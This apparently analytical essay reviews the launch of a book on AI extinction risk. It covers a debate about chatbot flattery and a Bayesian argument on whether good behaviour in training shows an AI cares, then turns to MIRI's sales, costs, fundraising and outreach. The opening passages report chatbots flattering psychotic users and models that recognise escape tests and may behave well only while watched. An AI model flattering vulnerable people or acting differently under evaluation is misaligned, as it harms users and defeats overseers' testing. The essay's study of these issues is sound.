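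Mounk thought this was terrible but saw no sign of a strange new desire. Companies train chatbots to please users, who can give each answer a thumbs up, and also set rules about what chatbots must not say. He thought the two had conflicted in this case and the wrong one had prevailed. He compared the chatbot to a welfare official who wants to help the person at the desk but is sometimes prevented by regulations. Such an official may act inconsistently without secretly wishing to do harm.

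Soares said he wasn't claiming that the AI was malicious, only that it had picked up a drive its makers didn't intend. In long conversations, chatbots have told people in a psychotic state that they are the chosen one and don't need sleep, even though a chatbot will say no if you ask whether it should do this. People would be concerned about a therapist who did the same and blamed a conflict between wanting to be liked and following the rules.

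Mounk disputed this, saying that two conflicting instructions were enough to explain the behaviour. Soares accepted that training on users' approval was a good explanation of how the flattery arose. But he thought that a system instructed to be both kind and honest would mix the two, and would not tell a sleepless person that Sam Altman was coming to visit. Mounk granted the point for the sake of argument.

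Soares had answered only part of the objection. He showed that the chatbot hadn't misunderstood its instructions, since it could state the right behaviour when asked. That rules out Mounk's other suggestion, that it was like a literal-minded computer following badly written orders. It doesn't rule out a conflict, because people under pressure also break rules they can recite. Soares had spent much of the hour explaining that nobody knows how such systems work, so his claim that a conflicted one would produce a mixture was a guess.

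He gave Greenberg a better answer to a very similar objection, admitting that the line between the two explanations was blurry. If no one who rated answers during training was close to psychosis, the ratings couldn't distinguish helping users from flattering them, and the model may have learned flattery because it was easier. This answer is compatible with Mounk's explanation, since approval was part of what the company trained for, but it still means the system pursues something the company didn't want.

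Greenberg pressed a further point, twice. Each new version of ChatGPT had been easier to control than the one before, so wasn't the problem on its way to being solved? Soares replied that good behaviour in training is what one would expect both from an AI that cares about people and from one with some other drive that happens to overlap with caring. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what follows:

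new odds that it cares = old odds × P(good behaviour if it cares) ÷ P(good behaviour if it doesn't)

If both probabilities are close to 1, good behaviour barely changes the odds that the AI cares. But the probabilities are unlikely to be equal once millions of people use the system in ways its makers never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a caring AI behaves well in 99% of unfamiliar situations and an uncaring one in 90%. Each good result then multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, and ten in a row multiply them by about 2.6. Greenberg was therefore right that a better record should give people some hope.

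With the same figures, one bad result multiplies the odds by 0.01 ÷ 0.10, cutting them to a tenth. It takes about 24 good results to make up for that, which supports Soares's view that the rare disasters reveal more than the many ordinary conversations. The calculation does not account for an AI that recognises a test and behaves well until it no longer has to. Soares told both Mounk and Boyd that newer models had begun to output comments during staged escape tests that the situation looked like a test.

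## After launch week: circulation, cost and MIRI's own assessment

The MIRI employee who wrote the release-day post said that the project had consumed "approximately all of my life force" for six months, and planned to "go collapse for a bit". The book dropped off the New York Times hardcover list a week after reaching it. Once the preorders had run out, MIRI relied heavily on readers, video makers and foreign publishers to keep people reading and discussing the book.

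### Reading groups, reviews and videos

On publication day MIRI put a list of discussion questions online and invited reading groups to apply for support, which might include free copies and help finding someone to lead the sessions. Members of a reading group have a deadline for each chapter and other people to argue with, unlike supporters who preordered mainly to raise the book's ranking. MIRI has not said how many groups applied or how many copies it gave them.

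MIRI also asked readers to review the book on Amazon and Goodreads, and to write essays or make videos about its ideas. MIRI told them not to worry about following "a Perfectly Polished PR Strategy". It said it didn't expect everyone to agree with every claim, and that one of its main goals was to get people talking, including people with no connection to policy or technology.

The most substantial response came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. By March 2026 its video series AI in Context had retold the book's disaster story and core arguments, and MIRI recommended it as likely to appeal to a wide audience. The companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to MIRI's supplement and to critics of the book, including Joe Carlsmith and the philosopher Will MacAskill. The supplement answers objections in MIRI's words, so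 viewers who follow the links to critics get a fairer account of the opposing case than readers of the book do.

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers, later based a video on the book's tenth chapter, about why alignment is difficult. MIRI publicised both videos in its newsletters without giving viewing figures.

For the anniversary in September 2026, MIRI gave away 1,000 e-books. The day before, the news site Zeteo had published an essay by Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. It was the first of a pair, and the technology critic Paris Marx was to argue the opposite case the next day. The editor still introduced Soares as the co-author of a New York Times bestseller, though the site's summary misstated the book's title as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Die*.

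### Year-end lists, translations and the paperback

The New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible all named the book one of the best of 2025. Booklist, a review magazine that many librarians use, made it an Editors' Choice, according to the American publisher's description as reproduced by a German bookseller. The Guardian chose the book even though its reviewer had challenged the book's use of past disasters. Audible sells audiobooks, so its list is partly a promotion of its own stock. These selections gave the publisher new phrases for its advertising at the end of the year, when people buy books as presents, but nobody has published figures on how they affected sales.

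Translations took longer. Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were on sale by March 2026, and Dutch, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean editions by the end of June. At that point MIRI's summer newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), still listed German and Mandarin editions as expected later in the year. The German edition was evidently out, or about to be, by 28 September, when Linß reviewed it as a new book with a cover picture from the publisher Droemer. MIRI doesn't appear to have announced the Mandarin edition since.

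The Mandarin edition matters more to MIRI's plan than its likely sales suggest, because the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would achieve little without China. MIRI described a global readership as "an important first step" towards the political will for international coordination. In the same newsletter, it asked anyone who knew content creators in the countries with new editions to get in touch. MIRI could not count on a community of ready buyers in Bulgaria or Japan like the one behind the American preorders.

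Vintage scheduled the British paperback for 17 September 2026, one day less than a year after the British hardback. The Portobello Bookshop in Edinburgh listed it at £12.99 and put the New York Times label above the praise from Tegmark, Fry and Wong.

No sales total has accompanied any of these editions. MIRI gave none in its December 2025 fundraising appeal or its March and June 2026 newsletters.

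### Selling cinema tickets the same way

In March 2026 MIRI asked its supporters to help a film as they had helped the book. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows the film-maker Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, as he tries to find out whether AI will turn out well. It features Yudkowsky and many others with different views. The film-makers interviewed two MIRI staff members, but MIRI had no part in producing it.

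MIRI considered the film comparable to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a way to alert officials and the public. The film was due out on 26 March, and MIRI told supporters they could help most by maximising sales on the opening weekend. As in the book's preorder drive, it expected strong early sales to widen distribution, with more cinemas showing the film for longer and a better chance of release abroad.

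MIRI had advised against buying the book in bulk, but for the film it suggested bringing groups or even buying out a whole cinema, and offered to consider helping with the cost. A cinema deciding whether to keep showing a film has no obvious reason to care whether one person or a hundred people paid for a full house.

The film's team told MIRI that the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, more than the average documentary sells in its entire run. That is a low standard, and MIRI admitted that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass". Still, 80,000 is at least eight times the book's first-week American hardcover sales. The comparison shows that a film can reach more people quickly than a book can, but not that the appeal made a difference, because nobody has said how many of the tickets MIRI's supporters bought.

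When the film moved to the streaming service Peacock, MIRI asked supporters for reviews, short videos and recommendations to friends, nearly the same list as on the book's release day. MIRI, which had no control over the script, also wrote answers to common questions for newcomers, covering points it wished the film had treated in more detail.

### What the launch cost

MIRI has never published a budget for the launch. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said it expected its total spending for the year to be about $7.1 million, and that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income". It repeated the authors' pre-publication warning that "unless the book dramatically exceeds our expectations, we won't ever see a dime".

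MIRI's spending was not especially high in the year of the launch. From 2019 to 2024 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, with the peak in 2020, when its staff was largest. The book therefore didn't require a much bigger organisation, although it must have taken up a large part of the existing one.

MIRI's projection for 2026 allows a rough guess at the scale. It set aside $3.2 million for outreach out of about $8.1 million, with $2 million of the outreach money going on staff and $1.2 million on programmes. If it had divided its 2025 spending in the same proportions, outreach would have cost:

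7.1 × (3.2 ÷ 8.1) ≈ $2.8 million

The launch could have cost more or less than this figure. Outreach includes some work with policymakers that had little to do with the book, but MIRI probably spent an unusually large share on communications in 2025. It also leaves out everything MIRI spent on the book in 2024 and whatever Little, Brown paid for printing and promotion. MIRI has not disclosed the publisher's advance, the advertising bill or the publicist's fee, and it hasn't estimated what its employees' time on the book was worth.

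Without those numbers, nobody outside MIRI can compare the launch with other ways of spending the money. Each million dollars spent would come to about $110 to $185 per American hardcover sold in the first week, using the earlier range of 5,400 to 9,200 copies. That would be absurd for an ordinary publisher, but the money also paid for interviews that, according to MIRI, have had millions of views. If that means only two million, each million dollars comes to 50 cents a view. A donor could reasonably use either figure, depending on whether they think it takes a whole book to change somebody's mind.

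### The fundraiser and the two large gifts

MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, because large donations in 2020 and 2021 had made one unnecessary. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve, enough for 15 months at its projected spending of $8 million a year. It wanted enough for 24 months, or $16 million, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the results.

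| Source | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 donors | $1.8 million | December 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, matching the first donations | $1.6 million | December 2025 appeal |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million | Offered in January 2026 |
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $10 million | Shortly afterwards |
| Total | $16.3 million | |

The fundraiser itself brought in $3.4 million, about 57% of the target, but was still the largest in MIRI's history. With the two later gifts, MIRI roughly tripled its reserves.

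It's unclear how much of this money came in because of the book. There were 195 new donors, but MIRI didn't say how many of them had read the book or heard the authors in an interview. MIRI hadn't made an appeal for six years, so some may have known of it long before the launch but had no occasion to give. The new donors also gave only 38% of the money from individuals, and 155 returning donors gave the rest. More than two thirds of the money from individuals arrived on or after Christmas Day, including $582,000 on the last day of the year. The deadline for matching money is enough to explain that rush.

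Lower cryptocurrency prices, however, may have reduced donations. MIRI has often received large donations from people who own cryptocurrency, and prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025. The book could have attracted donors whose money only replaced what others had stopped giving, and the totals wouldn't show it.

The two large gifts make up 79% of the $16.3 million, so any estimate of how much the book raised in donations depends mostly on whether it prompted them. MIRI didn't attribute either gift to the book. It reported that the anonymous donor wanted the fundraiser to reach its goal, and the size of the gift fits that explanation. In January MIRI had reported just over $1.6 million from individuals, which left it a little under $2.8 million short after matching. MIRI gave no reason for Moskovitz's gift.

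By then donors had other reasons to support MIRI. Its technical governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. The book may have influenced either donor, or helped convince them that MIRI could carry out a large project. They could equally have given because AI had improved so quickly, or because they liked the governance work. MIRI has published no explanation from either donor.

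### How MIRI judged the launch

MIRI called the launch "a success" in its December newsletter but was more cautious in its longer fundraising appeal. There it wrote that the goal was a world that understood the situation and responded adequately, not media coverage, and that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. It also acknowledged that journalists were often polarised, some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

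MIRI did see promising signs. It said mainstream reports on the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence. Staff found that friends and strangers knew more about the issue and took it more seriously. Meetings with policymakers felt more productive than they had a year earlier, and several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking.

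Some of these signs are much better evidence than others. Friends of MIRI's staff don't represent the public, and strangers who discuss superintelligence with a MIRI employee aren't much better. Outsiders can more easily check the change in press coverage, but MIRI didn't count the articles or compare them with the coverage before September. Policymakers' interest could have grown because AI systems had improved. The members of Congress are the best evidence because they connected their own change of view with the book, though they too may only have been polite. MIRI was also asking for $6 million when it made this assessment, so it had a reason to list good signs and deserves more credit for its caution.

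By March 2026, Representative Brad Sherman, who had held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing in January, had announced that he was pushing for legislation to keep AI controllable. His announcement referred to the book. MIRI welcomed the bill but said international coordination was still necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares had also joined other researchers in briefing Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting.

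On 30 April, seven months after the book's publication, Sanders hosted an online forum about the existential threat from AI. MIRI reported that he told viewers "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate.

By the autumn, MIRI was writing that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It linked the change to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and over a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. In *AI #185*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation turned this "into an avalanche". If the book had an effect, it was more likely on the earlier, slower shift that Mowshowitz describes.

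### Questions about budgets and success

Some people wanted firmer evidence before they donated. In an online discussion of the fundraiser, one commenter asked MIRI to list its outputs over several years and what each had cost. The commenter suspected that MIRI was hiding much of its work for fear of speeding up dangerous research, and thought this was a poor way to raise money from the public.

A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that secrecy was not the reason. MIRI publishes some of its outputs and, in some years, part of its budget. But it wants the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one exhaustively, so it looks for donors who are content to fund a range of experiments and accept that many will fail. The employee said that donors who want to buy a known product should give MIRI less.

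The commenter objected that other charities also change their projects often, yet still have to tell donors which ones succeeded and how anyone could know. The commenter asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes, and how MIRI had established that they achieved their goals and that the goals were worth achieving.

The employee answered the first half of that, saying that MIRI's early mathematical research and the book both felt like "a slam dunk", while a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The employee also explained that MIRI tends to ask whether a project is worth doing and then look for the resources, sometimes from allies who will pay for a particular project. The employee didn't say whether such allies had paid for any of the launch, which is another reason not to infer its cost from MIRI's annual spending.

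Funding long shots is a respectable approach to philanthropy, and the employee was frank about a failure, but they didn't say how MIRI would have recognised a failed book. "Slam dunk" is also much more confident than MIRI's official position that it was too early to tell. MIRI had published preorder targets in advance, so it could set measurable goals. It doesn't seem to have published similar targets for the effects it wanted the sales to have, such as how many members of Congress would speak publicly about extinction within a year.

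### A larger team with different work

MIRI (2025) wrote in a hiring notice that its communications team had spent the year on the "singular goal" of making the launch go well, and had neglected some other things. It hoped to add between two and eight people within three months. By March 2026 the team had grown from 5 people to 13, an increase at the top of that range.

One of the jobs MIRI advertised was for an analyst to track "what is actually working" and which ideas were confusing people. The notice includes an imagined team meeting in which a colleague has tested half a dozen metaphors for one common confusion and found the one people understand best. Supporters had wanted this kind of test for the book's cover, and the launch would have been a good occasion for it, since MIRI could have tried different explanations in the many interviews. MIRI later publicised the survey from the Harvard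 event. It didn't say in its March newsletter whether any of the eight new people was the analyst.

MIRI also planned to spend less time on new material and more on helping other people use what it already had, since it had noticed that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem from sources they trust. The advertised jobs included building a network of journalists and video makers, and one possibility mentioned in the notice was paying a young creator a few thousand dollars for a series of TikTok videos. The recommendations for *The AI Doc* and the 80,000 Hours video fit this plan.

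In June 2026 MIRI announced its most visible new project, AI StopWatch, a channel where its writers publish news and commentary seven days a week, with daily digests and a podcast. It provides the running news coverage that Duleba had wanted to add after lasting content such as the book.

StopWatch also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to listen to it about extinction. A year earlier, Soares had argued against using milder worries to lead people to the subject of extinction. Although MIRI can answer that its writers give their honest views on the smaller subjects and don't hide the larger one, it is now trying a version of the gradual approach it declined to use for the book.
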